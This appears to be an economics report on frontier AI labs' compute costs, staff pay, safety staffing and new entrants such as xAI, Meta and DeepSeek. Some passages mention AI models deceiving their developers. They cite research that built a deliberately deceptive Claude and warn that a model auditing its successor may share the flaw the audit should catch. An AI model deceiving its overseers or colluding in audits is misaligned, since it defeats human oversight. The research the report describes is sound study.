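**Supplier investment** can include a hidden discount. In October 2025, AMD announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of its chips and receive warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The warrants vest in stages as OpenAI takes the chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. If AMD shares traded at $200, the warrants would be worth $32 billion in full, or more than $5 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's real cost is therefore lower than the invoiced price, and price data would not show the difference. AMD has good reason to offer the discount, since a large customer helps it compete with a rival that has 86% of the market.

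Nvidia supports customers too, by financing smaller cloud companies that buy its chips. TrendForce lists a possible cut in that financing among the reasons demand for memory might weaken. In the few-buyers model, sellers have a reason to pay to help new buyers enter the market when large customers hold the price down. Both companies' behaviour is consistent with this, but each could equally be spending to take market share from the other.

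A developer can avoid Nvidia's profit margin by **designing its own chips**, and threatening to do so may get it a lower price even if it keeps buying from Nvidia. Google has gone furthest with this, but its chips need the same memory as everyone else's, so designing them did not protect it when memory prices quadrupled.

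## Market data: researchers, engineers and safety staff

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on its staff between July and September 2026, or more than $100,000 per person per month (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). The numbers come from an amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November, according to Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*. Dividing the quarter's bill by the roughly 5,300 people on the payroll at the end of September, and then by three months, gives about $107,000. This is the average cost of an employee to the company rather than a monthly salary, because about $1.1 billion of the bill was stock.

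### What an average employee costs

At that rate, the average Anthropic employee costs about $1.29 million a year, of which $830,000 is stock and $460,000 is salary, bonus, benefits and employer's taxes. The true figure is probably higher, because Anthropic was hiring quickly and had fewer people during the quarter than at the end of it.

The calculation also leaves out restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that staff mostly earn over four years. Anthropic will not record their cost until it completes its listing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that the company then expects to record $23.7 billion over an average of 2.1 years. That is about $4.5 million per person on the September payroll.

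OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 employees, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the figure, which Quartz says comes from financial projections that OpenAI showed to investors, so it is less firm than one from audited accounts. Total stock pay equals 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* gives an average of about 6% for 18 earlier technology companies.

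All these averages include lawyers and sales staff, and a few very large grants pull them up. The offers that made headlines during Meta's 2025 hiring campaign are an even worse guide to ordinary pay. Visa applications are more useful, because American employers must state a salary for each foreign worker they sponsor. NDTV's *Anthropic Salaries For H-1B Workers Revealed* lists the salaries Anthropic stated for 2026, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* gives some from 2025. City AM's *Anthropic* covers the accounts of Anthropic's British subsidiary, which had 43 employees in 2024.

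| What the figure measures | Per person, per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, stock only, average for 2025 | $1.5 million |
| Anthropic, all staff costs, average at the rate of July to September 2026 | $1.29 million |
| Anthropic's British subsidiary, all staff costs, average for 2024 | £560,000 |
| Anthropic, base salaries of technical staff in 2026 visa filings | $134,000 to $1.38 million |
| Anthropic, base salaries of 14 technical staff in 2025 visa filings | $300,000 to $690,000 |
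| OpenAI, base salaries of 29 technical staff in 2025 visa filings | $200,000 to $530,000 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, base salaries of 4 technical staff in 2025 visa filings | $450,000 to $500,000 |

Only two Anthropic salaries in the 2026 filings exceeded $1 million, and reinforcement-learning researchers, who train models by trial and error, had base salaries of up to $500,000. A technical employee at a frontier developer therefore probably earns a few hundred thousand dollars in cash, plus stock that may be worth considerably more. Thinking Machines, a newcomer, offered each of its four sponsored staff at least $450,000. Four salaries are too few to show that newcomers pay more in cash, but a company whose shares might turn out to be worthless would have reason to do so.

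### Pay agreed at hiring and gains on shares

A stock grant's accounting cost is based on the shares' value when they are granted and excludes later gains. In June 2025 Dario Amodei received 1.717 million restricted stock units, which Anthropic's filing records at $9.26 million. By December the same units were worth about $30.3 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Exame (2026) calculated that an employee who received $100,000 of stock in 2023 would have held about $23 million on paper by August 2026.

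Those gains reflect investors' opinion of Anthropic rather than what it had to offer to hire anybody. But they raise what a rival must offer now, because staff who leave usually forfeit the shares they haven't yet earned. Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion in June 2026 after subtracting what staff must pay to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Staff could already exercise options worth $50.1 billion. The remaining $48.1 billion averages about $9 million per employee, though long-serving staff presumably hold most of it.

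When a developer's share price rises, the shares its employees have yet to earn become more valuable, so its staff become harder to hire away even if it hasn't offered anyone a raise. A new company would spend less to recruit people who have just joined a developer, have earned all their shares, or work outside the industry.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers want computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to choose their methods, as well as money. Buying chips can therefore also help a newcomer recruit researchers. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), one or two important hires can bring in others, and an important departure can set off more. A newcomer that poaches one team leader may then find the next five people easier to recruit, while the laboratory that lost the leader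 has to pay more to keep them.

The supply of ordinary staff seems fairly elastic. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 less than two years later, far too many to have come mainly from the other frontier developers. Some staff came from technology companies outside the group. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. The supply of senior researchers is harder to increase. Noam Shazeer moved from Google to OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper moved from Google to Anthropic, but neither move added a researcher to the industry as a whole.

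### Who hires from whom

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, mapped AI workers' moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. They used about 535 million employment records from Revelio Labs, which compiles people's online career histories. They counted a job as an AI job if its title or description contained a term from a list of AI keywords. Each time someone left an AI job for a different company, the researchers drew a link from the old employer to the new one. They did this separately for companies based in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and ignored moves between regions.

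AI hiring became more concentrated. The tenth of companies that hired the most took 55.8% of the AI workers who changed jobs in 2010 and 73% in 2022. For workers leaving other kinds of job, the share stayed at about 83%, so the gap narrowed, but AI hiring remained less concentrated.

Li and colleagues also tested whether companies that had hired more people in the past went on to hire disproportionately more. They estimated an exponent that equals 1 if a company with twice as many past hires gets twice as many new ones. For AI jobs it was 1.046 in the United States, 1.035 in Europe and 1.239 in Southeast Asia, while for other jobs it was slightly below 1 everywhere. An American company with twice the past AI hires of another would therefore get about 2.07 times as many new ones, barely more than double. In Southeast Asia it would get 2.36 times as many.

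The companies at the centre of the network changed more often in AI than in other jobs. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, which scores a company highly if it attracts people from other high-scoring companies. In the United States, 72.6% of companies in the top tenth for AI were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% for other jobs. A company outside the top tenth was about three times as likely to enter it in AI as in other jobs.

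These results apply only loosely to frontier developers. The American network contains 2,255 companies, so a tenth of them is about 225, and the ten most central include Walmart and General Motors. The data end in 2022, before the hiring boom that followed the release of ChatGPT. The method classifies a move by the job the person left, so it excludes a physicist who joins an AI laboratory and a graduate in a first job, but includes a machine-learning engineer who becomes a product manager elsewhere. The study measures how people who already work in AI move between companies, and can't show how many new people a rise in pay attracts to the field.

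### What would show power over pay

A company can hire a large share of available workers by paying more than anyone else, so a high share of hiring doesn't show that it holds pay down. In the few-buyers model, the markdown (how far pay falls below the value a worker adds) depends on both the buyer's share of hiring and the elasticity of labor supply. A hiring network gives a rough measure of the share but doesn't measure the elasticity.

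Comparing pay with revenue is no better. Anthropic's yearly revenue per employee is $6.6 million, about five times what an employee costs, but that is an average, and compute accounts for much of it. The relevant figure is the revenue one more employee would add, minus the cost of the chips he or she would use, and no filing includes it.

A convincing test would use pay changes unrelated to the staff themselves, such as those caused by a merger or a company-wide correction to salary bands, and measure how many more people quit where pay fell behind. Suppose a laboratory paying 10% less than before loses people 20% faster, an elasticity of 2. Economists commonly double this number to allow for the recruits the laboratory also loses, which gives a supply elasticity of 4 for that one employer. Staff would then be worth about a quarter more to the laboratory than it pays them. If the same pay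 cut made it lose people 100% faster, the gap would be only 5%.

No published study appears to have run such a test on frontier developers. Rising share prices would make the test difficult, because someone with $9 million of unvested options may stay despite a pay cut that would otherwise have made them leave.

There are a few hints of employer power. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that some companies had resorted to strict noncompetes, which stop departing staff from joining a rival for some time. A noncompete makes the supply of staff to rivals less elastic, but a researcher with several offers may have received higher pay in return for signing one.

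Anthropic makes job candidates a single offer and does not negotiate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This resembles the single price in the few-buyers model, but the tenfold range of salaries under one job title suggests that Anthropic can make an exceptional candidate a much higher offer. Overall, the size of pay packages and the speed of hiring suggest that developers compete hard for researchers and have less power over researchers' pay than the small number of employers implies.

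### Can compute replace researchers?

A shortage of chips makes researchers more valuable if they can substitute for chips, and less valuable if they are useless without chips. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a developer raises its compute per researcher when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

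Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each developer chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. If that is right, then

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H is headcount, w is average pay and r is the rental price of a unit of compute. Over the decade compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and developers greatly increased the compute behind each employee. Fitting the equation gives σ = 2.58, so staff and compute look like strong substitutes.

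Whitfill and Wu then changed what counts as an input. New ideas may need testing at close to the scale of the best current model, and a thousand times more compute buys no more such tests if the models have also grown a thousandfold. So they replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for, which is research compute divided by the compute used for training (times a constant). This adds a term to the equation:

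ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The answers differ because the price of a unit of compute fell, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than pay. Staff took a shrinking share of spending in both versions. If compute was getting cheaper, the shrinking share means that developers were switching from staff to compute, but if experiments were getting more expensive, it means that they could not easily use staff instead.

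The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, and much of the pay data comes from job adverts and similar sources. The biggest weakness is the data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every developer in every year. The number of frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data regardless of cost, which probably pushes the second estimate towards zero. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate uses somewhat better data, but if its equation were correctly specified, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the result.

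### What dearer chips do to pay

Whitfill and Wu were interested in whether AI could speed up its own development and didn't work out what their estimates imply for pay. The following calculation does so, and does not come from a published study. Suppose that developers keep their research budgets fixed and that chips become 10% dearer. Then

change in demand for researchers = compute's share of spending × (σ − 1) × 10%

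Anthropic's accounts give a rough guide to compute's share of combined spending on compute and staff. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and about $3.15 billion on staff, so compute's share was 74%. Both figures cover the whole company, including serving customers. With that share, demand for researchers rises by about 12% if σ is 2.58 and falls by about 7% if σ is 0. How much pay changes depends on how many people join or leave the field in response.

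| Supply elasticity of researchers | Change in pay if σ = 2.58 | Change in pay if σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4.4% | −9.7% |
| 5 | +1.6% | −1.4% |

A newcomer that bids up the price of chips could thus raise researchers' pay both by hiring some of them and by making the rest more valuable to their employers. Alternatively, its chip purchases could partly offset the effect of its hiring on pay. The fall in the last column is also too large if developers respond to expensive chips by training smaller models, because each frontier experiment then costs less.

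Developers can now replace people with compute more directly than they could in 2024, by running their own models as staff. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing the amended prospectus, that the value of Anthropic's own Claude usage, at the prices customers pay, overtook its monthly staff costs excluding stock in April 2026. Usage grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September.

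Customers' prices include a profit margin, so the real cost of this usage was lower. But if Anthropic could have sold the capacity, it also gave up that revenue. So far, Anthropic has added people along with compute, and its headcount grew more than fivefold while Claude took over most of the coding. This is more consistent with compute and staff being complements than substitutes, at least for the company as a whole. Some researchers expect this to change. Axios reports that they think the time in which their expertise commands a premium is running out, and they want to secure their money before AI systems can do more of their work.

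### How many safety staff there are, and what they earn

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people inside and outside the companies worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. His estimate for 2022 was about 400. Such counts depend on how safety work is defined, since it overlaps with product work.

Pay data for safety staff is even harder to find. Anthropic calls most of its technical employees "Member of Technical Staff", and its visa filings don't show which of them work on safety. If its safety researchers earn about as much as their colleagues, a university or charity could perhaps match the cash pay of one or two of them. But it has no shares to offer, and shares make up about two thirds of Anthropic's staff costs. The pay gap between working inside and outside a developer is therefore mostly stock, and it has widened as share prices have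 risen.

Some of that stock may return to outside organisations as donations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi explains that Anthropic has created a special class of voting share for employees that depends almost entirely on how much stock they pledge to charity. If even a small part of the pledged stock went to safety research, charities could offer better salaries, though the same money would also raise the pay needed to hire the people they want.

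Some people move between safety and capability work. Lilian Weng led OpenAI's safety systems team before she co-founded Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2026 she was reportedly rejoining OpenAI to do capability research on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. One example doesn't show how common such moves are, and job titles can't be used to track them when everyone has the same title.

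### What one more safety hire adds

Suppose a laboratory creates one new safety post and fills it. The field grows by one only if the person would otherwise have done something else. If the recruit comes from another laboratory, that laboratory may hire a replacement, perhaps from a university, which then looks for one too. Each search pushes pay up slightly, until somebody new enters the field or somebody leaves a post empty. The average result is

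people added to the field = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where demand elasticity is the percentage by which employers cut their safety staff when pay rises by 1%. For a charity with a fixed budget it is 1, since a 10% rise in pay means about 10% fewer people. The table uses that value for everybody. Its last column shows the effect of a different event, in which no employer creates a post but one more qualified person becomes willing to do safety work at the going rate.

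| Supply elasticity | One new post: people added to the field | One new post: people lost by other employers | One more willing person: people added to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

If supply barely responds to pay, new jobs mostly move existing people between positions, and the field grows through training new people. If supply responds strongly, the number of jobs limits the field's size, and someone who joins usually takes a job that another person would have done. Over a few months, the top row probably fits experienced safety researchers best. The growth since 2022 suggests that elasticity is higher over several years, but it doesn't measure that elasticity, because interest in the subject grew at the same time as pay.

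Universities and charities are more likely to be left with unfilled posts, because a developer with billions in revenue can match a rival's offer. Some of their work may be hard to replace, such as independent tests whose results no developer can keep private. A professor who leaves also stops supervising students, which reduces the number of people entering the field a few years later.

By the same reasoning, if a newcomer wants to hire a tenth as many safety staff as already exist, their pay rises by about 6.7% when the supply elasticity is 0.5. This is between the 4.5% and 14% thresholds calculated earlier from Jensen and colleagues' model, so the newcomer would make its rivals less safe if the safety tax is low and safer if it is high. With a supply elasticity of 5, pay rises by only 1.7%, which is below both thresholds.

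A more sceptical version of the displacement argument is that a company will pay for safety work that benefits it commercially, by preventing lawsuits and embarrassing failures, until another dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. Someone who takes such a job does work the company would have bought anyway. If they also accept lower pay out of concern for safety, the company saves money and may spend it on developing capabilities faster.

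The argument holds only if any competent person would do the job equally well, which is doubtful where success is hard to measure. A researcher who cares about the result may look for a hidden flaw after the required tests have passed. The argument also applies only to work with a commercial payoff. Research on whether a much more capable model would deceive its developers may not make money for years, and a company guided by profit alone would do too little of it even if plenty of people were available.

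### Buying safety work with compute

A laboratory that can't find enough safety staff may be able to run more copies of its model instead. According to Rai, Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that it increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits. A model can write thousands of test conversations, try them on the system being evaluated and sort the answers for a person to check. It could also propose and run small experiments on training methods, if a computer can score the results.

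An Anthropic employee costs an average of $1.29 million a year, or about $25,000 a week. That would rent roughly 54 H100 chips for a week at the mid-October transaction price. If a model running on fewer chips can do one person's weekly auditing work in the same time, replacing the person saves money. The cost of automated work then limits pay for that kind of task, as it does for substitutable workers in Jackson and Kanik's model.

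Developers can then expand routine testing as far as their supply of compute allows. This helps a newcomer, which can audit its own models without hiring auditors from its rivals, although in a chip shortage the audits compete with training runs and paying customers for compute. People who can judge whether an automated audit has missed something become more valuable, since each can oversee far more work. Relying on a model to test its own successor is also dangerous, because both may share the fault that the test should find. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that using AI to build AI could pose a considerable safety risk, particularly if it speeds up progress.

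### Money and mission

In August 2026, Axios quoted a single unnamed source who said Dario Amodei worried that new staff were joining Anthropic for the money. Readers soon replied online that Anthropic pays more than any other company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*. Published figures don't establish that. OpenAI's stock pay alone averaged more per employee in 2025 than Anthropic's total recorded cost per employee in the summer of 2026, but Anthropic's total excludes its restricted stock.

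The worry is plausible, but high pay also attracts committed people who could not otherwise afford to leave another career. Suppose, with invented numbers, that modest pay attracts 200 qualified applicants, of whom 160 care about the mission, while high pay attracts 2,000, of whom 400 care. Suppose also that 90% of those who care pass the interviews, as do 20% of the others.

| | Modest pay | High pay |
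|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass the interviews | 152 | 680 |
| Of those, people who care about the mission | 144 | 360 |
| Company with 150 posts: staff who care | 142 | 79 |
| Company with 600 posts: staff who care | 144 | 318 |

A small company does better with modest pay. A company with 600 jobs to fill gets more than twice as many committed people by paying well as by paying modestly, but they make up about half of its staff instead of nearly all of it. Anthropic has grown from something like the small company into something like the larger one.

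Anthropic asks candidates about putting the mission before the share price. One applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Candidates have discussed the question on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at AI companies. Anyone who has read about the question can prepare a good answer, so it probably screens candidates less well than it once did.

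Motives hardly matter in safety work that anyone can check, such as finding a way to make a model give instructions for a cyberattack. Motives matter more when someone has to recommend delaying a release on uncertain evidence, because a large shareholding gives even a committed employee a reason to hope that the evidence is wrong.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, with a public warning about the danger of AI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on his departure that none of his equity had vested, because staff must stay for six months before they receive any. He therefore had no Anthropic shares that could lose value because of his warning, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

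## Case histories: what happened when developers entered

Like Jacob Coxon, all seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Anthropic's founding in 2021 is the first of four entries that show where a newcomer's staff, chips and money came from. The second is xAI's founding in 2023. The third is Meta's hiring campaign of 2025. Meta had built AI models for years, but the campaign affected rivals much as the arrival of a rich newcomer would have. The fourth is the arrival of Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run.

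| Entry | Staff | Money | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | Founders from OpenAI | At first, wealthy individuals, several of them worried about AI risk; later Google and Amazon | Rented |
| xAI, 2023 | Founders mostly from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft | Elon Musk and outside investors | Nvidia chips, mostly in its own data centre |
| Meta's new laboratory, 2025 | More than 50 recruits, mostly from rivals | Advertising profits | Mostly Meta's own data centres |
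| DeepSeek, 2025 | Mostly people trained in China | A hedge fund | Nvidia chips, limited by American export controls |

### Anthropic and the argument about splitting a laboratory

Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Their departure moved experienced people between companies without adding any to the industry, but it probably did attract new money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million, and he would probably not have given the same sum to OpenAI.

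*Is there an analysis of the common consideration*, a question on the forum LessWrong, sets out the case against splitting a laboratory. The argument is that people who used to cooperate start to compete. They hurry towards very powerful AI while safety research elsewhere goes no faster, and they neglect their own safety work in favour of capabilities.

The same post lists five considerations on the other side:

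- The two laboratories may also compete on safety, to attract staff or to prepare for regulation.
- Splitting a team can make its members less productive.
- Competition may speed up routine engineering but slow the discovery of new approaches.
- If a second laboratory was bound to appear, it is better that careful people run it.
- Competitors stop publishing their capability research sooner, which slows everyone else.

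An invented example shows how much the second point could matter. Suppose a laboratory's speed rises with the square root of its staff. If it splits in half, each half works at 71% of the original speed and would have to work 41% faster just to bring the frontier back to where it would have been. But Anthropic grew to thousands of employees, so most of its effect on the industry must come from the people and money it attracted later. Some of its safety staff came from outside the developers. Joe Carlsmith, for example, came from a charitable foundation, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

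The best evidence that the split made OpenAI hurry comes from 2022. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic the following year that OpenAI's leaders, after hearing rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, decided to release their own, ChatGPT, within weeks. Anthropic has said that it had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it. If both accounts are right, a newcomer can speed up a rival even while holding back its own product. OpenAI would surely have released a chatbot eventually, so the rivalry may have changed the date by only a few months.

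### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Dario Amodei has defended Anthropic's strategy in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and rivals copy its practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models.

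Anthropic also argues that safety research needs advanced models. Vox described a team at the company trying to build a deceptive version of Claude to see whether standard training would remove the deception. A weak model might not deceive well enough to make the test useful.

The race to the top is supposed to work partly through competition for staff. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. This makes economic sense, because when researchers are scarce and care about a safety practice, a rival has to adopt it, pay more, or do without those researchers.

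The blogger thezvi, who quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic competes on both safety and capabilities, which leads rivals to copy its safety practices but also to build more powerful models. He thinks even the best current safety practices are far from adequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place.

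Liron Shapira, a commentator quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), argued that Anthropic makes building AI look acceptable for everybody. If people who take the danger seriously are building it, others can say the danger must be manageable.

Anthropic has also warned that slowing down could let the least cautious developers catch up. That matters most if the first developer to automate AI research gains a lasting lead. Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit, doubts that it would, and told Olson in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that bottlenecks would take years to solve. If he is right, there is less to gain from being first, and Anthropic has a weaker reason to stay at the frontier.

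### A former employee's criticism

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and resigned in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he wrote that he left partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better.

He believes Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI, and helping Chinese developers, who could train their models on Claude's answers (distillation). He is more worried about cooperation, because he thinks Anthropic's hostile view of its competitors and of China has held back agreements that might slow everyone down.

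Zarkesh thinks these two problems share a cause. Anthropic justifies its speed by saying it can't trust others to lead, so a kinder view of its rivals would weaken its reason for racing. He admits he reasoned this way himself, and he later called his earlier opinion of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "far too cynical", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

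Zarkesh's example of a missed opportunity is OpenAI's decision to publish how well its successive models predict text. Developers usually guard these figures, and OpenAI had no promise that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh sees the figures as a possible basis for an agreement on pace, although he concedes that they are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is and that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits it.

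He also credits Anthropic for its alignment research, its work on regulation and some costly recent decisions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security. The transfer enlarged the safety staff without taking anyone from a rival.

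Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the delay less weight because outsiders can't check the original start date or the new one. But the blog accepts that something was really delayed, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered Zarkesh publicly. Four days after the letter, Amodei published his second essay, in which he defended the strategy in general terms. Zarkesh then objected that Amodei had mentioned OpenAI's disclosure dismissively.

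Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic's staff justify racing is valuable because he knows the company from the inside. But he was not there when it was founded, and he does not estimate how fast the industry would have moved without it. The research group METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That supports the claim that Anthropic advances the frontier, but METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI, which other developers can use too.

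### xAI buys 100,000 chips

xAI was a minor developer for its first year. In 2024 it installed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a disused Electrolux factory in Memphis, in what it says was 122 days, and says it doubled the number in another 92. It saved time by using an existing building and running gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for enough power from the grid. Residents and environmental groups complained about the turbines' exhaust, a harm to outsiders that has nothing to do with what the models can do.

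The first 100,000 chips would have cost about $3 billion at roughly $30,000 each. That is under 3% of the $115 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in during the financial year that ended in January 2025. Rents for H100s fell during 2024, so growing supply outweighed any upward pressure from xAI.

The clearest case of displacement involved Tesla, another of Musk's companies. CNBC reported in June 2024, citing internal Nvidia emails, that Musk had asked Nvidia to redirect 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla to his social network X, which worked closely with xAI. Tesla was to get chips from X's later orders instead. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to put them. If so, the swap put to use chips that would otherwise have sat idle. Either way, the chips went to a different company without a change in price, so a price index would not have recorded the shift.

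Sam Altman reportedly worried that xAI would soon have more compute than OpenAI. OpenAI turned to Oracle for capacity that Microsoft wasn't supplying fast enough, but OpenAI's growth would have been reason enough to do this even without competition from xAI.

Without xAI, Nvidia would probably have sold the chips to other customers, including cloud companies that rent to xAI's rivals. The Memphis data centre probably would not have existed. Anthropic took over the data centre in 2026, so a competitor ended up using some of the chips that xAI had kept from its rivals.

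### Meta's hiring campaign

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's new laboratory. Google and OpenAI then cut back their work with Scale, presumably because a competitor now owned almost half of it. The purchase disrupted rivals' data supply as well as their staffing.

Altman said that month that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though at least one person who moved to Meta denied getting one. The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down half as much.

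Such an offer looks less strange beside Meta's capital investment, which was roughly $72 billion in 2025. The offer comes to $62.5 million a year, or about 0.09% of that amount. If a researcher could make the investment even 0.1% more productive, the offer would pay for itself. A developer with fewer chips has less to gain from the same person, so this is one way abundant compute raises pay for a few people.

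The Wall Street Journal reported that by August Meta had hired more than 50 people for the laboratory, including over 20 from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google and two from Anthropic. Nearly all of them already worked on AI, so the campaign came close to fitting the assumption that developers compete for a fixed pool of workers.

The Verge reported that OpenAI told staff it was reviewing their pay, and in August gave special bonuses to about 1,000 of them, some worth millions of dollars. If the bonuses averaged $1 million, which is a guess, they cost OpenAI $1 billion, most of it for people Meta had not approached. Once Meta's offers were public, OpenAI could no longer keep everyone else's pay down by making individual deals.

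Amodei said Anthropic would not match offers to individuals, because that would be unfair to their colleagues. Anthropic lost few staff, which may show that mission matters to researchers, but its employees also held shares that were rising quickly in value.

Meta began losing staff to the rest of the industry within months of outbidding it, and some of those who left were new hires. Wired reported that two researchers, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division, and soon afterwards Yann LeCun, its longtime chief AI scientist, said he was leaving to start a company.

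Most of the recruits would presumably have stayed where they were if Meta had not approached them. Pay at OpenAI would probably have risen anyway, since the company's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later. The timing suggests that Meta prompted the special bonuses, but Meta can't account for the general level of pay.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, took few people from American laboratories. A Hoover Institution study found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China. The company bought many of its Nvidia chips before the United States tightened export controls. In staff and money, DeepSeek's entry fits the own-resources assumption better than the other three entries do.

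In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) compared investors' responses to two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models came close to the best available, but R1 was far cheaper. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, against $60 for OpenAI's comparable model. It said the compute for training cost under $6 million, less than a tenth of one estimate for GPT-4, but this figure left out earlier research, and analysts later doubted it. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens, and running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, though it was much slower.

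| | After DeepSeek R1 (24 to 27 January 2025) | After Kimi K3 (15 to 17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not available | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and after K3, but different companies lost the most. According to Taboga, this was because R1 made investors think AI might need fewer chips, while K3 gave customers another supplier at about the existing price. Zhipu AI had the best open-weight model until K3 arrived, and it had few other businesses to rely on. Alibaba has many, and its share price hardly moved. In the entry models' terms, R1 lowered expected demand for an input, while K3 threatened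 to take business from rivals.

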